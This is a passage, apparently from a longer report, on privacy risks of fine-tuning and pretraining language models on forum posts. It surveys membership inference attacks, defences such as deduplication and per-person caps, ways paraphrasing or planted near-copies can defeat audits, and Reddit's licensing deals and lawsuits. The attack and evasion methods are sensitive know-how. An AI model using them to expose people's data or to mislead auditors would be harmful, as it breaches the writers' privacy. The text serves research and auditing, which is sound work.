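The tester doesn't need much material. A single email per person gave an AUROC of 73% on the Enron data. For news sites, the AUROC was 62% with one article and 68% with 50. The choice of reference model matters more. Replacing GPT-Neo's own base model with GPT-2 lowered the Enron AUROC from 88% to 74%.

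Even so, the test is poor at identifying which members of a large group were in the data. Suppose someone screens 10,000 Reddit users, of whom 100 were in the data, and accepts a false alarm rate of 1%. The test would correctly flag one or two people and wrongly flag 99. It is more useful to someone who already has reason to suspect that a particular person was included.

### Learning the people as well as the group

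As training continued, the model got better at predicting new texts by the people in its data and worse at predicting texts by people outside it. It had therefore learned the habits of the people in its data, not only the texts they supplied. The test worked better as this gap grew, with a rank correlation of at least 99.4% on every dataset.

Using a larger model did not make it easier to detect whose writing was used. GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights predicted news articles better than the 125-million version, but the gap between training text and other text was about the same, and so was the AUROC, at 65% and 66%. In contrast, word-for-word copying grew steadily with model size in Borkar and colleagues' experiments. Two sizes of one old model are too few to show that detection is also no easier in models thousands of times larger.

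A developer who wants a model to imitate a community without imitating its members can leave some members out of training altogether, then compare how well the model predicts new posts by included and excluded members. If it predicts both groups' posts equally well, it has learned how people in the community generally write. If it predicts the included members' posts much better, it has also learned how they write as individuals.

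### Stopping early, clipping and removing repeats

The gap widens during training, so stopping early would limit it, but a developer who stopped in time to protect people would have a much worse model. The test reached 95% of its final AUROC after only 5% of the training on news articles and 18% of the training on Reddit comments, and the model's predictions kept improving long after that.

Kandpal and colleagues also tried clipping gradients. A gradient is the change to the weights that a text calls for, and clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit C to that length:

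$$g \rightarrow g \cdot \frac{\min(C, \lVert g \rVert)}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

Clipping gradients had no effect on the test, even with a limit so low that it applied to nearly every gradient. Clipping would help if unusual people caused unusually large changes, but the gradients from planted users' texts were about the same size as everyone else's.

Removing repeats within each person's data worked better. In the news data, 11% of articles were exact copies of others from the same site, and one consumer website had about 3,000 copies of a notice about care homes. Deleting the copies lowered the AUROC from 65.7% to 59.1%, and the share of sites detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 4.3% to 1.8%. This step takes little effort, and every developer should take it. It does not fully solve the problem, since the AUROC was still 88% on the Enron emails, from which the researchers had already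 removed exact copies.

Marta's sign-off would also remain after this step, because her ten posts are otherwise different. Searching each member's posts for private catchphrases like hers and removing them would barely change the community voice, since the other members don't use them.

### What a cap on each person's texts costs

Limiting the number of texts per person was the most effective safeguard. For planted news-site users with a recurring 10-token phrase, the AUROC fell from 77% with 100 articles each to almost chance with five articles each. The results on Reddit were similar.

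A limit of five texts per person would leave very little to train on in most communities. The 136 Enron senders would supply 680 of their 91,000 emails, and the 5,194 Reddit users would supply 26,000 comments out of a million. At that limit, collecting a million comments would take 200,000 people. Kandpal and colleagues say that caps work only for applications with many users, and that protecting small datasets is an open problem.

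Small groups also have a problem that no cap can fix, because each person's share of the data is large even when everyone contributes equally. In a club of 20, that share is 5%, whether the members supply five posts or 500. Adding people does help. When the researchers went from four months of Reddit comments to six, the number of users almost doubled and the AUROC fell from 60% to 56%, though the two datasets differed in other small ways.

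On the bakers' forum, a cap of ten posts would cut Oskar's contribution from 2,000 posts to ten. If nobody else had written more than ten, 8,010 posts would remain, and the model's voice would change:

- "Right then, bakers" would open 410 posts, or 5% instead of 24%.
- The doorstop museum joke would rise from 3.0% to 3.7%.
- Marta's sign-off would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, because she keeps all ten of her posts in a smaller archive.

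The cap protects Oskar and leaves Marta slightly more exposed. A cap of two would reduce the archive to at most 2,000 posts, so Marta's share would still be at least 0.1%. She would be safer only because her sign-off would appear in the archive twice instead of ten times.

Whether the capped model imitates the forum better depends on what it is meant to imitate. If the community voice consists of habits that many members share, then giving one man a fifth of the data distorts it, and the cap corrects this. But a daily reader would notice that a greeting they usually see on every fourth post had nearly disappeared. A few heavy posters may also answer most of a forum's questions, and a cap would then remove much of its expertise along with their mannerisms.

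Counting posts by author also misses texts that involve several people. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes an algorithm that links each record to everyone it belongs to, then keeps as many records as it can without leaving anyone with more than a set number. If the forum's developer counted a quotation as belonging to the person quoted, a cap of five would keep at most five of the 41 copies of Marta's post about her divorce. A cap by author would keep nearly all of them, since 41 different people posted them.

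Kandpal and colleagues also tried differential privacy for individual texts, which lowered the Enron AUROC to between 65% and 68%. But according to *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024), this kind of guarantee is weaker for people who contribute more texts.

### Stronger tests from January 2026

Two studies from January 2026 detect training texts in fine-tuned models much more reliably than earlier methods did. Both use membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training data rather than whether any of a person's writing was.

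*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tests whether a text was used in fine-tuning by examining only the tokens that the fine-tuned model guesses wrongly. Training changes little where a model already predicts the right token confidently. Where the model guesses wrongly, training on the text raises the probability of the right token, even if another token remains more likely. At these positions, the test compares the right token's log probability in the fine-tuned and base models, then divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. If the changes at four such tokens are +1.2, +0.9, +0.3 and −0.3, the score is 2.4/0.3, or 8.

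On Wikipedia text and a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, this test identified 66.3% of the training texts at a 1% false alarm rate. The best earlier method identified 17.5%, and a simple comparison of average losses, much like Kandpal and colleagues' score applied to one text, identified 5.2%.

How the developer fine-tunes the model greatly affects how many training texts can be detected. The table shows the share detected at a 1% false-alarm rate on a set of news articles.

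| Model | All weights fine-tuned | Adapter only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

This benefits projects like RedditPersona, which train adapters, but the protection is weaker for larger models. Adapters also give up some quality.

The test did poorly on Enron emails. Across four models it caught 1.7–3.4% of the training texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, although its AUROC was between 72% and 89%. Ilić and colleagues do not explain the low detection rate. Shared boilerplate is a likely reason, because an email outside the training data can contain the same disclaimer as hundreds inside it and score just as highly. Ilić and colleagues also joined consecutive texts and cut them into pieces of 128 tokens, so one piece could contain emails by two people. The result is therefore weak evidence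 about how easy it is to detect a particular sender.

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar weakness in averages. Fine-tuning on a specialised subject makes a model much better at predicting that subject's jargon, even in texts that weren't used for training, and a few such words can dominate a text's average. The paper's test slides short windows along the text and calculates the fraction in which the fine-tuned model predicts the tokens better than the reference model. A 12-token sentence has ten three-token windows, so if the fine-tuned model does better in eight of them, the score is 0.8, however large or small the differences are. The final score averages the results for several window lengths.

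Over eleven datasets, the test raised the average AUROC from 75.4% for the best earlier method to 83.9%, and the share caught at a false alarm rate of 1% from 5.2% to 14.6%. But it needs long texts. On a set of lessons, its AUROC was 83% for texts of 512 tokens and 61% for texts of 64 tokens, which is closer to the length of a forum post.

The best defence in their experiments was to paraphrase some of the training texts that most influenced the model. The test then did no better than chance, and the model's predictions were no worse. However, the lessons they tried this on were written by another AI model and had no community voice to lose. On the bakers' forum, paraphrasing could remove the slang and jokes that the developer wanted the model to learn.

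Either test could in principle be adapted to detect whether a person's writing was used, because Kandpal and colleagues show that a tester can average any score for single texts over several texts by the same person. It isn't clear how much this would help, since the new tests look for traces of training on one exact text, and these may be much fainter in the person's other writing. The 2026 figures show that fine-tuned models reveal more about their training texts than earlier tests suggested, so a developer who relies on Kandpal and colleagues' simpler score may also be underestimating the risk to members.

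Someone can also appear in the training data without having written any of it. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether a model was trained on information about a named person. They give the model the name and a few clues, question it using techniques borrowed from police interviewing, and measure how similar its answers are. The test needs only the generated text, so it also works on chatbots that don't reveal probabilities. Its AUROC for people reached 97%.

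Their theoretical argument assumes that a model never produces true facts about someone who isn't mentioned in its training data. In practice, models can guess such facts correctly, as they do with email addresses, so a correct answer about Marta's ex-husband would not prove that the forum had discussed him.

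## Membership tests on models trained on web text

Fine-tuning on the bakers' forum uses only 10,000 posts, so each post can leave a noticeable trace in the model. Pretraining, the first and largest round of a model's training, uses far more text. OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on 4 trillion tokens. If that text included Marta's ten posts, at 100 tokens each, they would make up one part in 4 billion of it.

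Other difficulties besides size are that a model may see a text only rarely and that the web is full of near-copies, as *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains. A text that the developer never used can therefore overlap heavily with one in the training data.

### The likelihood ratio attack

Researchers have studied membership inference for about a decade. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on models trained on hospital discharge records, where a person's presence is itself sensitive. One of the strongest versions for language models is the likelihood ratio attack, which has five steps:

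1. Collect a large pool of texts that includes the one in question.
2. Train many reference models in the same way as the target model, each on a random half of the pool, so that about half of them train on the text.
3. Measure every reference model's loss on the text.
4. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on the text, and another to the losses of those that did not.
5. Measure the target model's loss on the text, and compare the heights of the two curves at that value.

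If f(x) is the target model's loss on text x, the score is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(f(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(f(x))}.$$

Suppose the loss on one of Marta's posts averages 2.8 among models that trained on it and 3.0 among the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.7, the score is also 2.7, meaning that this loss is 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the post as if it did not. That is weak evidence because the two distributions overlap so much. About 30% of models that trained on the post would have a loss above 2.9, closer to the average for models that did not.

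The attack is the counterfactual test again, with a curve in place of each average.

### Thousands of reference models

Only a large company could afford to retrain a leading model even once for such a test. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* measures how well the attack works when cost is less of an obstacle. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on up to 50 million web texts each.

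With normal training, in which a model sees each text once and the amount of text grows with the model, the AUROC was between 55% and 70%. More reference models would not have helped much, since doubling them from 128 to 256 barely changed the result. Larger models were not consistently easier to test. The AUROC was highest for a model with 85 million weights and lowest for one with 489 million.

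Repetition made membership easier to detect. On a model with 44 million weights, the test had an AUROC of 62.0% after one pass over the training data. When the researchers trained the same model on half the data twice, keeping the total number of tokens the same, the AUROC rose to 74.4%. The test did not improve at very low false-alarm rates, which matter most for an accusation.

### Detectable text that a model will not repeat

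Earlier research often assumed that a text which is easy to detect as training data is also easy to extract. Hayes and colleagues tested the attack on a model with 140 million weights, using a pool of texts, half of which were training data. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently identified as training data, 287 were not.

The researchers then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated its chance of producing the next 50. Extracting even the easiest of the 713 with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts. They found no correlation between the two risks.

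Membership inference depends on how much training changed a text's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability ended up. If training raises the probability of Marta's post from one in 10⁴⁰ to one in 10³⁸, the post has become 100 times as probable, but the model will still practically never produce it. A disclaimer repeated many times in the training data is easy to extract, but leaving out one copy would hardly change its probability.

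A developer who tests only for copied text, or only for detectable membership in the training data, may therefore miss the other risk. However, the experiment used a tiny model, and larger models copy more, so the two risks may occur together more often in commercial models.

### One post or a dozen

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a more realistic experiment. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training before its chat training, with the same data in the same order except for 7,814 documents they swapped in. Each of these had a partner of similar type, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of the two the model trained on. As the reference, they used the institute's own model, which had not trained on either document in any pair.

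Among documents that were new to the model and used once, the inserted one gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but the average gain was only about 2% in the probability of each token. With one threshold for all documents, the test caught 3.8% of the inserted ones at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one in 500 of the texts checked was in the training data, more than 99% of the texts it flagged would be false alarms.

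Forum posts were much easier to detect. With a threshold set on similar posts, the test identified 52% of posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The posts' scores varied less than those of long documents, so a small shift was easier to detect. But this result depended on a reference model almost identical to the target, which no outsider has for a commercial model. After chat training, the AUROC for these posts fell from 96% to 75%.

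The test also worked better on text the model had seen more often. It detected 6% of scientific papers that the model had seen once, 14% of those seen twice, 41% of those seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times, though the last three figures come from only about 100 pairs each. By this measure, Marta's much-quoted post about her divorce would be far easier to detect than anything else she wrote.

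Pooling texts also works. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a 5% false-alarm rate. They needed 87 pairs when they used the published version of the model from before this stage of training as the reference. A handful of forum members could supply that many posts, but they would also need an equal number of comparable posts that the developer had not used.

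If a membership test uses an unfair comparison, testing more posts only makes a wrong answer look more certain. Banaei and colleagues compared StackExchange posts with 13 papers they had not inserted into the training data. The papers looked like training data in more than 99.9% of trials because the model had trained on other papers, which made all papers more probable.

### The missing false-alarm rate

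Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this problem rules out such tests as proof. To convince a judge, a tester has to show how often the test would accuse a developer who had not used the text. If the test T makes an accusation whenever its score falls in a range S, that rate is

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\right],$$

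where D₀ is the developer's training data without text x. Estimating the rate directly would mean retraining the model many times without the text, on data that the tester has never seen.

Testers use substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues object to each of them. Some measure false alarms on texts written after the model's training data was collected, but those texts mention newer events. Others compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff date, but this covers only a narrow period, and the developer may have collected a given website long before the cutoff.

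A third approach compares a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign the real name a higher probability, because it had trained on reviews and fan sites. Publishing a text changes what other people write, so the drafts are not a fair comparison.

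This objection is much weaker for most forum members, since hardly anyone writes about their posts, but it still applies to a post that others quoted. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often flag texts that weren't used in training but resemble texts that were. They argued that an accused company could use this to discredit an auditor in court.

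The statistics of these tests have improved. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, compare each disputed document with documents known to be unused, and calculate how unusual its score would be if the developer had not used it. They then list suspicious documents, keeping the expected share of false accusations below a chosen limit. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a similar guarantee.

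The guarantee of Niu and colleagues holds only if the unused documents are interchangeable with the disputed ones, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone can meet this condition for a commercial model. The method also needs the model's token probabilities and a few documents already known to be in or out of the training data. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might supply these, but a developer is unlikely to do so in a dispute. The framework is therefore most useful to an auditor whom the developer has agreed to help.

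### Rewritten and planted texts

A developer who expects a dispute could also reword texts before training. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge who cannot see the training data. The researchers fine-tuned adapters on original texts and on paraphrases that kept their meaning, then ran membership tests for the originals.

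On Hacker News posts, Ertan and colleagues' strongest test had an AUROC of 89% after training on the originals, 73% after training on paraphrases, and 58% after training on paraphrases with names, numbers and dates removed. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of training posts detected fell from 12.2% to 3.2% and then 1.6%. Paraphrasing protected less when they fine-tuned all the weights, and the AUROC stayed between 70% and 80%. They conclude that these tests are not enough on their own to prove that a text was used in training. Their experiments cover only fine-tuning, but detection after pretraining is harder even without paraphrasing.

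Outsiders can also manipulate a test by posting text that a developer later collects. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-weight model on data that included ten altered versions of each target text, but not the target texts themselves. The best test's AUROC fell from 62.5% to 2.2%, which means that it nearly always rated unused texts as more likely to have been in the training data than used ones.

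One could object that a near-copy ought to count as use. Mangaokar and colleagues therefore also counted any text that shared a run of seven tokens with the target. Planting texts that worked around this definition lowered the AUROC from 64.7% to 8.9%. They also proved that

$$A_{\text{clean}} + A_{\text{planted}} \le \delta,$$

where each A is the test's advantage over guessing, with and without planted texts, and δ measures how imperfectly the planted texts do their job. If δ is close to zero, a test that does well on ordinary data must do correspondingly badly on planted data. A malicious person could use this to support a false accusation, and a developer could point to the possibility whenever a test went against them. The experiments again cover only fine-tuning, so it is unclear how many planted texts it would take to mislead a test on a model trained on trillions of tokens.

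### Random codes and long copied passages

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. The simplest is a random string planted in advance. Suppose Marta draws one code from a list of a million and hides it in her posts, having first given a record of the draw to someone both sides trust. Later, she ranks all million codes by how probable the model finds them. If the developer never used her posts, her code is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. When she makes an accusation only if her code is among the top k of the set 𝒳, the false-alarm rate is at most

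$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

The chance of the code ranking in the top ten is one in 100,000. Calculating this does not require retraining the model, because the randomness comes from Marta's draw. She must choose the code at random, and it must be meaningless so that no one repeats it elsewhere. Her sign-off does not qualify because she chose it for how much she liked it.

The code may be hard to detect even if its false-alarm rate is low. A string in ten posts may leave no measurable trace in a model trained on trillions of tokens, and a developer's cleaning software may delete hidden text. The code also cannot help with posts that a developer has already collected.

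A second kind of proof is a watermark, which slightly favours certain words throughout a text. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports detecting a planted signal of this general type 73.4% of the time, at a 1% false-alarm rate, when a tenth of the training data carried it. Oskar wrote a fifth of the forum's posts, so his text could make up that share of the data for a model fine-tuned on the forum, but no forum could make up a tenth of the data for a model pretrained on the web.

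The third is long verbatim copying. If a tester tries |𝒫| prompts and there are |𝒰| plausible continuations, the chance of a coincidental match is roughly |𝒫|/|𝒰|. With only two plausible choices for each of 50 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵ continuations, so the chance of a coincidental match in 1,000 prompts is about one in a trillion. The estimate treats all continuations as equally likely, which they are not, but it leaves a large margin for error.

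### What a forum member can establish

If a model recites Marta's 60-token post about her divorce, she has strong evidence that the text was in its training data, but she cannot tell whether the developer took it from the forum or from another website that quoted it. If the model recited only her eight-word sign-off, the evidence would be weaker, and if it repeated only the doorstop museum joke, she would have no evidence.

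The writer of an ordinary post probably has no way to prove that a model was trained on it. Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities, so a tester has only their answers. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give a model the start of a text, collect many continuations and measure how much of the real ending they contain. On Wikipedia articles, the AUROC for versions of GPT-3.5 was at most 64%, and the newer GPT-4o was harder to test. They acknowledge that their Wikipedia test uses dates to separate articles used in training from unused ones, the practice that Zhang and colleagues criticise.

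Marta also cannot prove that a developer left her posts out of the training data, because a test may miss posts that were used but left only a faint trace. *Training Witnesses* (2026) reports that statistical methods can usually show only that data was used. It proposes a way to prove that data was not used, based on evidence recorded during training, which a forum member could not collect afterward.

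The developer's own records could show whether a text was in the training data. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

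## Reddit's licences and lawsuits, and what users agreed to

Members of Reddit can find out whether AI companies train on their posts without a membership test, because Reddit sells access to the posts and its terms allow it to. But those terms are an agreement between Reddit and the person posting, and posts often concern other people too.

### What a user grants by posting

People who post on Reddit keep the copyright in what they write and give the company a licence to use it. Redact, which sells software for deleting old posts, quotes the terms that took effect on 1 July 2026. They describe the licence as "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable", and give as an example "the right to use Your Content to train AI and machine learning models". This example was already in the terms in May, when Dr_Jeff (2026) recorded it in *Your personal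 data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training*, on a site where volunteers annotate terms of service.

If Marta's baking forum were a subreddit, "royalty-free" would mean that Reddit owes her nothing for her posts, and "irrevocable" that she cannot withdraw the licence. "Sublicensable" would let Reddit pass its rights to companies she has never dealt with. Only "non-exclusive" would favour her, because she could still publish the posts elsewhere or license them to others.

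Reddit's clause is far more specific than Scatter Lab's "new service development", which the Korean regulator found too vague to count as consent. Anyone who reads Reddit's clause learns that models may train on their posts. But much of the archive is older than today's chatbots, and someone who described a miscarriage on Reddit in 2012 could hardly have foreseen them.

The members' protections are mostly in two other documents, Reddit's Privacy Policy and its Public Content Policy. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) against several companies that collect its data, both are part of the user agreement, and the licence is subject to them. Reddit also bars outsiders from training models on posts downloaded through its Data API, the official channel for bulk access, unless they have a separate agreement. So if all 1,000 bakers wanted a model of their own subreddit, they would still need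 Reddit's permission to download the archive for it. They could presumably each hand over their own posts instead, since they own them.

### The deals and deleted posts

On 22 February 2024, Reddit and Google announced a partnership that gave Google automated access to Reddit's content for use in Google's products. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) puts the price at $60 million, or about 60 cents for each of Reddit's 100 million daily users. OpenAI also has a licence. Fortune (2025) reports that the deals helped Reddit raise money before it went public in 2024, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of Reddit's largest shareholders.

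Reddit argues that licensing contracts let it protect its users. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, told reporters that the agreements let it enforce "the right to delete your content". Companies with a licence may not use posts or comments that people have deleted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot* reports that licensees have to connect to a system called the Compliance API, which notifies them when a user deletes something.

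Pixel Envy's *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* raises the question of whether anyone can remove a deleted post from a trained model. Suppose Marta posts about her divorce in January, a licensee trains a model on the post in March, and she deletes it in April. When the licensee receives notice that month, it can remove the post from its stored data so that the next model will not train on it. The March model would need retraining.

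A deletion notice works much better when an AI product looks posts up as it answers, because the operator can delete the post from its database, as Scatter Lab could with Iruda's replies. Reddit's deletion rule therefore protects users well against being quoted by an AI search engine, but only partly against being memorized by a model.

A company without a licence gets no notices. *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion*, a 2023 blog post, gives an earlier example. Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit that researchers and moderators used, had trouble keeping up with deletion requests, and some people used it specifically to find messages that others had deleted. This was one of the reasons given for Reddit's decision to cut off Pushshift's access.

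### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025, alleging that the company's bots had copied its posts to train the chatbot Claude. Reddit says that after Anthropic claimed to have stopped, its logs showed more than 100,000 further visits. There are five claims, all under California law:

- **Breach of contract.** Anthropic broke the user agreement, which bans scraping (automated copying) without Reddit's consent.
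- **Unjust enrichment.** Anthropic profited unfairly from the content.
- **Trespass to chattels.** This old claim covers interference with someone's property, in this case Reddit's servers.
- **Tortious interference.** Anthropic disrupted Reddit's contracts with its users, which include promises about their privacy.
- **Unfair competition.** Among other things, Reddit alleges that Anthropic publicly said it honoured robots.txt, a file in which a website tells bots where they may not go, and then ignored it.

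The fourth claim concerns Reddit's members most directly. Reddit argues that it cannot keep its promise about deleted posts if a company trains on them without connecting to the Compliance API. According to The Decoder, Reddit says there is then no way to confirm whether deleted or sensitive posts are still inside Claude. Reddit wants damages for lost licence fees, the deletion of every Anthropic model and dataset containing Reddit content, and a ban on selling products based on them.

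Anthropic first responded by moving the case to a federal court in July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) reports the company's argument that most of the claims are really copyright claims, and that federal copyright law overrides them. The outcome depends a great deal on whether copyright or contract law applies. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, AI companies have had some success with the defence of fair use, which applies to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract.

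Copyright law overrides a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right being claimed is equivalent to one that copyright grants. Judge Trina Thompson found that Reddit's content met the first condition but that none of the five claims met the second, because each depended on something more than copying, such as how Anthropic gained access, the load on the servers or the promises to users. She sent the case back to the state court in an order entered on 30 March 2026.

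Thompson was deciding only where the case belonged, on the basis of Reddit's allegations, so her statement that the two companies "are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement" did not settle the contract claim. Anthropic's lawyer had accepted at the hearing that the agreement allows bots on the site but prohibits scraping, while calling Reddit's contract theory "an allegation of a bargain". In late September Rijo reported that Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on the merits.

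### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit filed its second suit, in New York, in October 2025 against three companies that sell scraping services (SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy) and one alleged customer, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. Reddit says they took its posts from snippets on Google's results pages because its own site was blocking scrapers. By its count, the three services collected almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025.

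Reddit also says it tracked marked data from Google's results into Perplexity's answers, much as Marta might plant a code in her posts. Tracking marked data this way is easier than finding her code in a model's weights, because a search product looks up pages and quotes them.

Reddit's main claims are under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. The technology here is SearchGuard, Google's system for telling human visitors from bots. Reddit therefore had to rely on the copyrights in its users' posts, most of which it doesn't own, and on another company's technology.

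SerpApi (2026) disputed both points in its motion to dismiss. It argued that Reddit is only a non-exclusive licensee, and that users wrote over 99.99% of the site. That figure is about right, since Reddit claims only tens of thousands of the site's billions of posts as its own. SerpApi also argued that a page anyone can read by typing a query has no access control.

In its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026), Reddit pointed out that the DMCA lets "any person injured" sue. It listed harm to users' privacy among the injuries, because it could not ensure that deleted posts were really gone. SerpApi had objected that Reddit named no user who had left the site over this, and Reddit answered that the law does not require one.

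Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the DMCA case go ahead, as MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on 31 July. According to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the reasoning was that SearchGuard counts as an access control even though people can read the same pages, just as a door with face recognition is still locked to others when it opens for residents. The comparison is rather generous to Reddit, because SearchGuard lets in anyone who isn't a bot.

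Engelmayer focused particularly on users' ability to delete posts. He accepted that the scrapers could have harmed Reddit's reputation by getting round it, because that ability helps people talk frankly about subjects such as addiction, fertility and trauma.

He dismissed a second type of DMCA claim, which concerns technology that prevents copying rather than access. He also dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims because copyright law overrides them. Four months earlier, Thompson had decided the opposite about Reddit's unjust enrichment claim against Anthropic, though the allegations were somewhat different. A forum considering a similar case could not reliably predict how a court would rule.

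The suit was still pending in early December 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI litigation, reports that Engelmayer has since let one DMCA claim against Oxylabs proceed as well. Perplexity has raised a free-speech defence, and SerpApi has countersued under antitrust law. The case is continuing without AWMProxy, which Reddit has been unable to find.

### Reddit's interests and its members' interests

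Reddit is the plaintiff in both cases, and any damages would go to the company. Its members' interests overlap with its own on deletion but on little else. Reddit counts lost licence fees among its losses, so a settlement in which Anthropic or Perplexity bought a licence would repair much of the harm it describes. Marta's posts would then be in the same models as before, with Reddit's permission, and she would have gained the deletion notices. If she objects to training itself, neither lawsuit can help her much.

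The terms that let Reddit sell users' posts also help it sue companies that did not pay for them, which few users can have expected. Engelmayer considered the rights that users grant Reddit, together with Reddit's contract with Google, and held that Reddit had plausibly authorised Google to put up SearchGuard.

Critics object that Reddit is charging for access to the open web. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argues that Reddit is claiming control over text it holds no copyright in, and over pages on somebody else's website. He thinks a win for Reddit would threaten search engines and archives, which also depend on software that reads public pages. He adds that Perplexity links to the posts it uses, as a search engine does. A Perplexity spokesperson, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*, said the company was defending "users' rights to freely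 and fairly access public knowledge".

There is a good case for open use of public posts, and it is stronger when someone other than an AI company makes it. People who answer strangers' questions on a public forum usually want others to find the answers. Researchers need posts in bulk to study eating-disorder communities, as Chu and colleagues did, or to show how easily a model can identify a pseudonymous writer, as Lermen and colleagues did. If access requires a licence costing tens of millions of dollars, Google and OpenAI can train on the archive, but a university group that wants to check their models for copied posts may not be able to afford access.

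The argument is weaker for training than for search. A search engine links to the post and its author, and can drop the post once the author deletes it. A model trained on Marta's story may reproduce it without her name or a link, even after she has deleted it.

### Public text that was not meant for the public

Both sides in these lawsuits assume that a post's author, or the author's licensee, can give permission to use it. Brown, Lee and colleagues, in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), argued that this assumption is mistaken.

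They start from contextual integrity, the idea that whether it is acceptable to pass on information depends on the setting in which someone shared it. Someone in a crisis who texts a helpline expects the counsellor to tell only the emergency services, and only if a life is at risk. A software developer may put a phone number on a public page just so that users of the software can call.

From this they conclude that text can be available to the public without being intended for it. Some is posted to hurt somebody, as when one person publishes another's home address. Many people write on open social media with only their acquaintances in mind. A language model can also make such text searchable in ways its writer never expected, and harder to correct or erase.

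Their second argument is that a person cannot give informed consent to training at all. One reason is that researchers were still working out how large the risks were. That reason is weaker than it was in 2022, because researchers have now measured copying, leaked details and user inference, though few people posting on a forum will know of these measurements. The other reason, which still applies, is that one person's private information also appears in other people's messages.

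They illustrate it with Alice, who tells Bob something private. If a developer deletes all of Alice's messages, Bob's reply still reveals it. If the developer deletes the whole conversation, the information remains in a chat without Alice, where Bob told Charlie. Reddit's deletion notices have the same gap, since a notice about Marta's divorce post would not cover the 40 replies that quote it.

Brown and colleagues recommend training only on text that people explicitly intended for fully public use, "both at present and into the future". Taken literally, this rules out nearly all community writing. Sites let people delete posts because people change their minds, so a post on a site with a delete button is not clearly meant to be public permanently. A developer who followed the rule could train on newspapers and encyclopedias but could not imitate a forum's voice.

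The argument about other people could also be used against memoirs, letters to advice columns and gossip, which disclose things about people who never agreed to it, and few would want a rule against those. It has more force against bulk training, because a memoirist decides which stories to tell and answers for the choice, while nobody makes that decision about each of the 16 million comments in a dataset like RedditPersona's.

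### Asking individuals and asking a community

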